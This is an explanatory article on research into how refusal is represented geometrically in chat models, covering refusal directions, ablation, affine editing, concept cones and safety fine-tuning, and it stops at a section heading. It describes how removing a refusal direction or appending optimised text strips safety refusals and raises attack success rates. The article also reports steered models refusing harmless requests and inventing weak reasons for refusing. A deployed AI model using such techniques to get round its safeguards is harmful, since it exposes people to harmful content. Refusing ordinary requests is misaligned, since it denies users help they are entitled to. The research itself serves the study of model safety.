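# Geometric explanations of refusal and other safety behaviour in language models

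## What a geometric explanation of refusal claims

During safety training, chat models learn to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware, and to keep answering harmless ones. A geometric explanation attributes a model's refusals to the positions of the vectors it computes as it produces its reply. On this account, harmful and harmless requests put these vectors in different places, and a simple shape in the vector space (one direction, a bundle of directions, a subspace, or a gap between clusters) governs whether the model refuses. The best-known version comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reports one such direction in each of thirteen open chat models. Rival explanations attribute refusal to smaller parts of the model, such as learned features, attention heads, or circuits of components that together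 carry out the behaviour.

If refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, anyone who can edit the activations can turn refusal off, and it may be possible to detect a harmful request by reading them before the model starts to respond.

### Two requests inside a transformer

Take two requests, one for a computer virus that destroys data and one for two benefits of going to college. The model splits each into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer adds to it twice. First an attention step brings in information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) computes a further contribution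 from the result:

x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Layers only add to the vector, so what an early layer adds along a direction stays until a later layer cancels it. This makes it reasonable to look for a direction that carries information through the network.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

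In chat models, a template wraps each request in fixed markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. The markers after the request are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for the virus and the college question, so any difference between the two activations there must have come from the request itself, through attention. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at these tokens because the model has already processed the whole request and is about to begin its reply.

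The first word of a reply often shows whether it is a refusal. In the models Arditi and colleagues studied, refusals opened with a few stock phrases, "I cannot" for Google's Gemma models and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Alibaba's Qwen. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that begin such phrases to get P, then took the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. For Gemma 2B, this number separated harmful from harmless instructions before the model had generated any text. It is still only a proxy for refusal, since one edited Qwen model began with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then supplied harmful content anyway.

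### Concepts as directions

The geometric accounts rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* illustrates this idea with an everyday example.

In that 2025 paper, an activation with a large component along a "furriness" direction represents the input as strongly furry, and pictures or descriptions of cats cluster together because they all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears. The analogous proposal for refusal is that the virus request produces an activation with a large component along some direction, and the college question does not.

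A model needs to represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The usual explanation of how it does this is superposition, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as storing features along directions that are not at right angles. Because these directions overlap, pushing an activation along one concept's direction also affects other concepts whose directions overlap with it.

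Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not among the "some". Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how a researcher defines it. In a network trained on Othello moves, linear readouts of whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while readouts of "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

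Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. "Refusal is a direction" is shorthand for a claim about, for example, Llama-3 8B, at one layer and one template token, on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Measuring and moving activations

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the operations. Suppose harmful prompts have an average activation of (3, 1) and harmless prompts have an average of (1, 1).

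**Difference-in-means** subtracts one average from the other: r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The direction of r is the line along which the averages differ, and its length, 2, is the distance between them.

**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The harmful average has a cosine of about 0.95 with r. The harmless average has 0.71, which looks high for a vector meant to represent the absence of refusal. It is this high because both averages lie well away from the origin. Measured from their midpoint, (2, 1), the cosines become 1 and −1.

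A **linear probe** classifies a point x by the sign of w·x + b, a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the harmful average scores +1 and the harmless average −1.

**Steering** adds a multiple of r while the model runs: x′ = x + αr. Adding r once to the harmless average gives (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1), which is the harmful average. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the shift was enough to produce refusal.

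**Directional ablation** removes the component of x along r. The result is x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Here r̂ = (1, 0), so the first coordinate becomes zero. If the model then stops refusing a harmful request, the refusal depended on that component.

Ablation sends the activation of a harmful request from (3, 2) to (0, 2), but harmless prompts sit at 1 on the first axis, so the result does not match the activation of a harmless prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) corrects for this with an edit that removes the component along r and then adds back the average component that harmless prompts have along r.

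| Starting activation | Subtract r | Directional ablation | Corrected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Subtraction reaches the harmless value only when the activation started at the right distance. In this example, ablation always overshoots that value and moves even an ordinary harmless activation, which the corrected edit leaves unchanged. The difference can be large in a real network. When Marshall and colleagues applied directional ablation to Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, the network produced strings of nonsense, while the corrected edit kept its text coherent. Many transformers still work well after plain ablation, so researchers need to check for each model whether the zero point matters.

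Yao, Li and Liu (2026) raise a related complaint in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Arditi and colleagues add r at its full length but ablate only its direction. Doubling r to (4, 0) would therefore change the addition but not the ablation. Both operations are legitimate, but they test slightly different claims about "the" refusal direction.

Probe weights and difference vectors are also different objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose a difference vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 1. If the units change so that every first coordinate doubles, the difference vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine falls to 0.8, although the model's behaviour has not changed. A cosine between two refusal directions therefore depends on how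 angles are measured, which Yao and colleagues find studies often leave unstated.

### How training teaches refusal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and trains it on prompts paired with the replies its developers want. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the reply, where p is the probability the model gave to each token after the prompt and the preceding tokens. The training data pairs the virus request with a refusal and the college question with an answer. The template tokens before both replies are identical, so training can lower the loss on both only if the activations at the end of the template come to differ enough to make "I cannot" likely after the virus request and unlikely after the college question. The loss doesn't specify how the activations should differ, so training may use a distinction the base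 model already has or build a new one.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For the virus request, the better reply refuses and the worse one complies, so training discourages complying directly, whereas SFT does so only indirectly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) doesn't use a frozen copy. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus a term that compares the odds of the two replies. An older method trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the reward the language model's replies receive.

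Researchers use rank and singular values to measure how many directions such training has changed. They put the shift that fine-tuning causes in each prompt's activation into a table, with one row per prompt. If every row is a multiple of (2, 0), the table has rank 1, meaning that one direction accounts for all of the change. Real data are never this neat. The rows (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) have rank 2, though nearly all of the movement is along the first axis. Singular values measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, in order of size. Here their squares are 8 and 0.02. The stable rank is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square, which is 8.02 / 8, or about 1.003. A stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates, but it doesn't show what that direction does.

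### Reading, control and origin

A geometric explanation is stronger if an observer can read the property from the activations, if changing the activations changes the behaviour, and if the explanation covers how training produced the geometry. Lee and colleagues describe the difference between reading and control as the difference between forming a representation and using it, and they complain that the literature often conflates the two.

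A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using a coordinate that plays no part in refusal. Suppose the example has a third coordinate, on which harmful prompts score 5 and harmless ones 2 because the two collections differ in writing style. A probe on this coordinate sorts the prompts perfectly, but if no later layer uses it to choose the first word, changing the 5 to a 2 leaves every refusal in place. The same problem could arise in studies of refusal, since Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, suggests a partial check, which is to alter the input in a known way and see whether the output of the same probe, without retraining, changes to match.

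High dimension also makes it easy for a probe to read the labels of the prompts it was fitted to. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, left out text categories with fewer than 4,000 samples because sets with fewer samples than dimensions become trivially separable. A probe fitted to 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly separate them perfectly, whatever the labels mean, so only its accuracy on new prompts counts as evidence.

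In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those that control the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively and broke its activations into 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the weights of an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's output, however, changed most when these probe-only features were removed.

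This result comes from one probe on one model, and the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. The ordering stayed the same, though, which agrees with earlier work on "amnesic probing" by Elazar and colleagues (2021). They removed the information a probe had found and saw that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that information.

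A direction can also control a model's behaviour without resembling the words it makes the model produce. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that made models carry out a task with over 90% accuracy, but yielded incoherent words when the models' own output matrix was applied to them. That matrix can detect less than a trained probe can, so the information may still have been readable by other means.

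An intervention can stop a model from refusing just by making its output incoherent, so a test of control has to check that the output still makes sense. Saglam and colleagues found that harmful and benign prompts were well separated in the final layer of the aligned models they tested, but in their unpublished preliminary experiments, pushing malicious queries towards the benign cluster produced incoherent text. Steering can also act through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use. If adding r produces a refusal, then r is enough to cause one, but showing that ordinary refusals depend on r requires ablation.

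*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that probes on intermediate checkpoints could linearly separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining, long before any safety training. A gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in a finished chat model may therefore come from pretraining. To attribute the gap to safety training, a study has to compare the chat model with its base model, or follow the activations through training, and ideally show which part of the loss pushed the two groups apart. Theory offers little help so far. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why a feature becomes linear in one model, layer and dataset but not in another.

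## One direction for refusal in thirteen chat models

The single-direction account of refusal began in the winter of 2023–24, when Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues tried to trace refusal to a circuit of individual attention heads and neurons. They found a rough outline of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, according to their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

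In their early work on Llama-2 7B, overwriting the outputs of six attention heads at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. But when they disabled the refusal heads on a harmful request, the model still refused strongly. Arditi took this to mean that other pathways could also trigger refusal.

They then looked for something that all these pathways might share. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request lead to the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal, and inserting it should cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions in the full paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

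The second prediction already had some support from 2023, when Zou and colleagues showed that adding a harmfulness direction made Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, refuse harmless prompts 8 percentage points more often. Removing refusal had proved harder. Rimsky and colleagues, also in 2023, changed a model's multiple-choice answers about refusal by steering it, but did not stop it from refusing in free text. The new claim in 2024 was that removing one direction reliably stopped refusals and left the output coherent.

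### Models, prompts and scores

Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters: four Qwen models, two Yi models, two Gemma models, three Llama-2 models and two Llama-3 models. For each model, they recorded activations at the post-instruction tokens on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, computed difference-in-means vectors, and kept one as that model's refusal direction.

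They tested on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. JailbreakBench is a benchmark whose ten categories include malware, fraud and disinformation.

Each reply to a harmful request received two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels the reply safe, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary refusal gets 1 on both scores and a harmful answer gets 0 on both. Gibberish gets 0 for refusal and 1 for safety, which helps distinguish a model that complies from one that has broken down.

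### Necessary and sufficient

The first causal test was directional ablation at every layer and token, which prevents the model from representing the direction. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the direction is necessary for those refusals.

In the second test, steering, the researchers added the vector at a single layer to the activations of harmless requests. If the model then refuses, adding the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal even when nothing in the request calls for one. Arditi describes this as a fairly strong intervention because it changes every token position, including those of the reply as the model generates it.

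The attention heads in Llama-2 were sufficient but not necessary. A direction can be both, because many heads can write to it and ablating it removes what they all write there.

More than one direction could pass both tests. If a direction in an early layer causes another to appear in a later layer, each could be necessary and sufficient. The tests also leave most of the process unexplained. The preview post lists as open questions how the model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request and how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

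### What happened to the replies

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse far less often and produce answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe. Since the safety score fell along with the refusal score, incoherent output cannot explain the drop in refusals.

Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. In the preview post, Gemma 7B declined to explain why gamification matters in education, saying it "can be harmful" and addictive.

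The reasons given in such replies are weak evidence about what the direction represents, because a model that has started to refuse may make up a reason. The replies therefore don't establish that the direction represents harm or that the model now treats gamification as dangerous. Arditi gives an example in which the conversation shown to Llama-2 already contained a refusal to explain how to make a pie, followed by the user's objection that pies are harmless. With no intervention, the model apologised and defended the earlier refusal, saying that it could not give instructions for a pie high in calories, sugar or unhealthy fats.

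The effect of ablation also seems to depend mainly on the middle layers. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi describes a follow-up on Qwen 1.8B in which ablating the direction in two or three middle layers worked about as well as ablating it everywhere, while ablating it only in earlier or later layers had little effect. He suggests that the model reads the direction in those middle layers. A reader who repeated the experiment on other Qwen models agreed that the middle layers mattered, but had to ablate seven or more of them to match ablation everywhere.

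Arditi and colleagues also tested the models' general abilities. With the direction removed, most models scored about the same as before on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), with somewhat larger changes in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that chat models refuse, so the drop may have the same cause as the lost refusals. These tests can miss subtler damage, but they rule out a general loss of ability as the reason the models stopped refusing.

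The small loss of general ability also helps to explain the paper's influence. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented on the preview post that he had not thought the result was a big deal, because he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. By the time of his comment, the paper had over 400 citations, and about 5,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had names referring to an adaptation of the technique.

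### Llama-2 and its system prompt

One table in the paper fits poorly with its title. Arditi and colleagues also tested models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that counts a success when a model supplies the harmful content requested. HarmBench specifies that each model should run with its default system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's request. The researchers reported results with this prompt and without it. For the Llama-2 models with the refusal direction removed, the success rates were:

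| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The largest model supplied harmful content for 100 of the 159 requests without the system prompt and for only 7 with it. HarmBench counts vague or incompetent answers as failures, along with refusals. But incompetence cannot explain a gap this large, because the same model could answer the same requests without the system prompt. The Qwen models supplied harmful content for roughly three-quarters of the requests or more in both conditions, and the system prompt made little difference.

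Llama-2's default system prompt is a long instruction to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is little more than a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. Llama-2 may therefore have refused because it was following an instruction. Ablation left its general abilities largely intact, including its ability to follow a system prompt. If so, Llama-2 can refuse in at least two ways. It has a learned tendency to refuse that depends on the refusal direction, but it can also follow an instruction to refuse without relying on that direction.

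Alternatively, the system prompt may act through a second direction. The preview post summarises a 2024 study of several open models, in which Zheng and colleagues found that system prompts hardly changed the separation between harmful and harmless requests but moved activations along a different direction that more directly affected the tendency to refuse. Ablating the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests would leave that movement largely in place.

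Llama-2 and Qwen differ both in the wording of the prompt and in how each family learned to treat system prompts, so comparing them cannot settle which difference is the better explanation. On either explanation, the refusal direction was not necessary for Llama-2's refusals under its default prompt, since the model still withheld most of the content after the researchers removed the direction.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. In these thirteen models, a single direction mediates most refusals of harmful requests sent without a system prompt. This limit matters in practice because developers commonly deploy chat models with a system prompt. It also affects how to read the other results, since a model that stops refusing under ablation in one setting may still have another way to refuse that the setting did not trigger.

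### Choosing the vector and the prompts

The method produces a difference-in-means vector for every layer and every template token, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on held-out prompts. Arditi called this choice the "most finicky part" of the method and the part he was least satisfied with. A critic could object that the researchers searched for a vector that controls refusal and then reported its control of refusal as a finding.

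The search was narrow, though, with at most a few hundred candidates per model in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Each candidate was just a difference between two averages. Arditi also points to evidence that most random directions have little effect on a model's behaviour, so the best of a few hundred random directions would be unlikely to switch refusal off. The final tests also used different prompts from those used to choose the direction.

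In the preview post, the researchers chose each direction only for its ability to prevent refusal. The same direction also caused refusals when they added it to the model's activations on harmless requests, which the selection method had not guaranteed. This check is weaker for the final paper, where they also considered induced refusal when choosing each direction.

The study selected one direction from a set of candidates, so it shows that at least one of them controls refusal, but others might too. The reader who repeated the layer experiment reported that vectors from different template tokens and layers each worked when he ablated them near the layer they came from.

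Another concern is that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in ways other than harmfulness. AdvBench, one of the sources of harmful instructions, is mostly blunt commands to do something criminal, whereas Alpaca contains everyday tasks. Arditi agrees that AdvBench is "not the greatest dataset" and that cleaner training prompts might improve the method.

The steering test partly answers this worry. Adding the vector to a question about yoga produces a refusal, which would not happen if the vector captured only a difference in writing style that later layers ignore. Some part of the vector must affect refusal, though other parts may be irrelevant. The direction also carries over to prompts with different wording. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* studied 14 languages and found that a vector from English prompts works in the others too.

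A harder problem is that the models refused nearly all of the harmful training prompts and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages cannot show whether the vector represents "this request is harmful" or "I am going to refuse". The preview post uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and allows that the directions may represent harm, danger or something with no simple interpretation.

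The later paper *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, groups prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether a dataset labels them harmful. The resulting vector is tied more closely to the model's behaviour. But refused prompts still tend to be more harmful than answered ones, so this grouping reduces but does not eliminate the overlap between harm and refusal.

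### Counting refusals by their wording

A list of stock phrases is a crude way to detect refusal, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. It can also print "As an AI" and then answer in full, as an edited Qwen model did.

The safety score guards against both errors on harmful requests because it depends on the reply's content. Arditi accepts that the score is only a rough check on coherence, and Llama Guard can misclassify a reply.

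The exact refusal rates for harmless requests are less reliable than those for harmful requests, because the safety score cannot confirm the refusal score. A reply to a harmless request will normally be safe whether the model answers or refuses. A model that opened with a stock refusal phrase and then helped would count as refusing. The printed examples are real refusals, so such openings are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

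Marshall and colleagues showed Llama 3 70B five worked examples and then had it judge whether each reply was a refusal, instead of using a phrase list. They too found that moving activations along a difference-in-means vector changed how often models refused, so the basic result does not depend on matching phrases.

### Whether zero means "no refusal"

How far directional ablation overshoots depends on where harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.2 and harmful prompts average 6. Ablation sets the value to zero, which puts a harmful prompt close to the harmless average. If the averages were 10 and 16, ablation would move a harmful prompt past the harmless group and leave it farther from that group than it started, at a value that might never have occurred during training.

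A reader of the preview post asked whether a different reference value would have been much less effective. Arditi replied that it worked about the same, because most harmless prompts have a component close to zero, while harmful ones have a strongly positive one. He added that this was why the team had tried ablation, and one reason it worked so much better than subtracting the vector.

His reply is an observation about the models he studied, and nothing in the architecture guarantees it. Marshall and colleagues argue that researchers have used "linear representation" for two different things. A linear function has no constant term, so it treats the zero vector as the absence of a concept. An affine function can include a constant and can therefore start from another point. If m is the average activation on harmless prompts and r is the difference-in-means vector, the two measures of refusal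 for an activation x are:

linear: (r·x) / |r|²

affine: r·(x − m) / |r|²

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts average (1, 1), harmful prompts average (3, 1) and r is (2, 0). The linear measure gives 0.5 for the harmless average and 1.5 for the harmful one, while the affine measure gives 0 and 1.

Marshall and colleagues' method, affine concept editing, sets the affine measure to a chosen value α:

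x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·m)r̂ + αr

The first three terms are the corrected edit from the two-dimensional example, and αr adds as much refusal as the experimenter wants. Setting α to 0 gives every prompt the same component along r as an average harmless prompt, and setting it to 1 gives every prompt the same component as an average harmful one.

The steering test in the preview post already did the second of these, since it set the component of harmless prompts to the average for harmful prompts. Only the ablation test used zero as the reference point.

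The affine correction changes little for most transformers in the original study. It mattered for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the recurrent network that produced nonsense under plain ablation. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and found that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. A failed ablation in a new model therefore does not show that the model lacks a refusal direction, because the edit may have used the wrong zero point.

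The correction does not affect the central claim about dimension, because it still changes only one coordinate and moves only the point from which that coordinate is measured. But the experiments also test more strictly whether one coordinate is enough. Marshall and colleagues applied the edit to all tokens at the output of one layer, so no information could bypass it. At a fixed α, every prompt leaves that layer with the same component along r. If refusal depended only on that component, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often.

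In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt were closer than under ordinary steering, but a gap remained at α = 0 and α = 1. It almost closed only when the researchers extended α to −0.5 and 1.5. In some of the other nine models, no steering method fully controlled refusal. Since the component along r was the same for every prompt, the remaining gap must come from something else in the activations.

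Marshall and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the vector may be flawed or that removing one direction may not fully erase the concept. In preliminary trials, LEACE, a more sophisticated method for erasing a concept, did not improve the results and often made them worse. Marshall and colleagues also edited only one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt a tendency to refuse from information that the edit left in place. Ablation at every layer is designed to prevent this.

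*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient descent to find further directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have different directions, but that these directions share a large component.

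## Several directions and cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues searched only among differences between average activations, which left open how many other directions control refusal. Tom Wollschläger, Jannes Elstner and colleagues instead searched the activation space directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025).

### Finding directions by optimisation

Their method starts from a random vector and adjusts its coordinates by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. The vector must pass Arditi and colleagues' ablation and steering tests, and ablating it should not change replies to harmless requests. The loss function measures how far the vector falls short of these requirements.

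The researchers tried this on seven chat models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B. They compared attack success rates, roughly the share of harmful requests that a judge model counts as answered. Under ablation, the optimised vectors did about as well as difference-in-means, with rates of 80.3% and 79.7% in Llama 3 8B, for example.

The side effects differed more. Ablating the difference-in-means vector lowers TruthfulQA scores, but the optimised vectors lowered them about 40% less while removing about as much refusal. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention, 47.8 with the difference-in-means vector ablated and 51.4 with the optimised one ablated. At least part of the original drop therefore came from something other than refusal that the difference-in-means vector had picked up.

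The search still depended partly on the older method. The researchers computed the loss using harmful answers generated by ablating the difference-in-means vector and refusals generated by adding it. They were therefore searching for new directions that reproduce the old direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every search may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

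### Concept cones

The next step was to look for a whole region of directions that all control refusal. A concept cone starts from N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, and contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

Every direction in the cone has to pass the same tests as a single refusal direction. With two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1), which would increase refusal along one axis and decrease it along the other.

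The optimiser adjusts the basis vectors while checking random directions between them. It has to check the basis vectors separately because they form the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. To test a finished cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and measured the attack success rate after ablating each one.

They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The maximum dimension depends on how much weakness one accepts, because the weakest directions in a cone get worse as its dimension grows. In Gemma 2 2B, these directions deteriorated markedly at five dimensions, so the researchers treat four as the maximum for that model. Within the Qwen family, performance fell off at a lower dimension in the 1.5B model than in the 14B model. The researchers write in the paper that larger models "appear to support" higher-dimensional cones. The summary on the Technical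 University of Munich's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, omits this hedge and states that larger models exhibit higher cone dimension.

They find it plausible that the trend arises because larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B against 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leave more room for perpendicular directions that affect refusal. If so, the trend may reflect the space available to the optimiser rather than a more elaborate refusal mechanism. The dimension also depends on the test, since most directions in the higher-dimensional Qwen cones could still induce refusal when added, even where ablating them no longer removed it reliably.

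Some evidence suggests that different directions within one cone work on different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from the four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few draws, this worked better than taking the same number of random samples from the model with a single direction ablated, but the advantage disappeared with many draws.

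In a working cone, ablating any one direction is enough to stop most refusals. This is evidence against reading a four-dimensional cone as four backups for refusal. Suppose a harmful prompt has an activation of (3, 3) and both axes belong to the cone. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 3). If the remaining component could sustain refusal alone, the model would still refuse. Since it usually doesn't, either the model needs several components together, or removing one of them weakens the others.

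### Why perpendicular directions can interfere

At a single layer, ablating one direction cannot change the component along a perpendicular one. If r·v = 0 and v has length one, then

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

But later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation, and those outputs can depend on both directions at once.

Suppose a model has an activation of (2, 2) and refuses if the coordinates sum to more than 3 after the next layer. There are two possible versions of that layer. A "separate" layer doubles each coordinate, while a "mixing" layer adds the smaller coordinate to both.

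| Activation entering the layer | After the separate layer | After the mixing layer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), no ablation | (4, 4): refuses | (4, 4): refuses |
| (0, 2), first coordinate ablated | (0, 4): refuses | (0, 2): complies |

Without intervention, the two networks are indistinguishable on this prompt, and the two axes are perpendicular in both. But in the mixing network, ablating the first coordinate also reduces the second from 4 to 2, and the network no longer refuses.

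Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, then ablated one direction and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if ablating either one does not change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer in the set. Ablation also shortens the activation, which slightly changes its cosine similarity with other directions, so real directions can only approximate this condition. The search penalises changes in cosine similarity instead of requiring no change.

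With this penalty, the researchers found five more directions one after another, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means vector and of the directions found before it. Ablating any of them made the models comply more often than ablating a random vector did, but the later ones had less effect. The models may contain only a few independent directions, or the search may get harder as more constraints are added.

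The best evidence that these directions affect refusal separately comes from ablating them together. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means vector. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain, as expected if they all capture the same thing.

An optimiser can also find directions that affect the output but that no ordinary text activates. To check whether this was true of the first of the independent directions, the researchers searched for text that would suppress it when appended to a harmful request. They found such text, and it made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Input text can therefore change the model's activation along this direction. But the search also rewarded text that made a compliant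 reply more likely, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of the compliance.

### What safety fine-tuning changed in Llama 3.1 8B

A direction that an optimiser finds in a finished model could have arisen at any stage of its training. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks that had previously worked on it, and measured how its activations changed. Meta had already given this model safety training, so the experiment shows what an extra round adds, not how the model first learned to refuse.

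For each layer, they recorded the activation at the position where the reply begins, before and after fine-tuning. They then fitted an affine map from the old activation x to the new one:

x(after) ≈ Wx + b

If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. If it had moved every prompt by the same amount, b would capture the whole shift and W would still be I. So W − I describes the part of the change that depends on the prompt.

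Singular value decomposition breaks W − I into steps. Each step takes the component of x along one input direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and adds the result along an output direction. For example, suppose fine-tuning adds three times an activation's second coordinate to its first, so that (1, 2) becomes (7, 2). The input direction is (0, 1), the output direction is (1, 0), and the singular value is 3. Pan and colleagues keep the input directions, which show which parts of the old activation the change depends on. They call the resulting space the safety residual space and its largest component the dominant direction.

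They use effective rank to count how many directions matter. Effective rank is the smallest number of components whose squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. In the earlier example, the squared singular values are 8 and 0.02, so one component accounts for 99.75% of the total and the effective rank is 1 at a 99% threshold.

Under SFT, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, then rose to a peak around layer 20 of 32 and returned to 1 at the last layer. Under DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's pairs of replies lead to more varied outputs. The appendix suggests a simpler reason for at least half of this difference. The SFT examples taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, which requires little more than one direction at the last layer, while the DPO examples contained full refusals and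 answers.

Fine-tuning lowered the average StrongREJECT score, a judge model's rating of how harmful the replies are, from 0.65 to 0.05 across the jailbreak attempts, and the model reached 90% accuracy in deciding when to refuse. The starting score depends on which attacks are averaged, since the appendix lists eight whose scores before training average only about 0.38. A reply containing only the label "unsafe" would also score close to zero, so the score cannot distinguish refusing from labelling. The DPO models, which were trained on real refusals, improved in the same way but needed more examples.

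### One dominant direction and several cues

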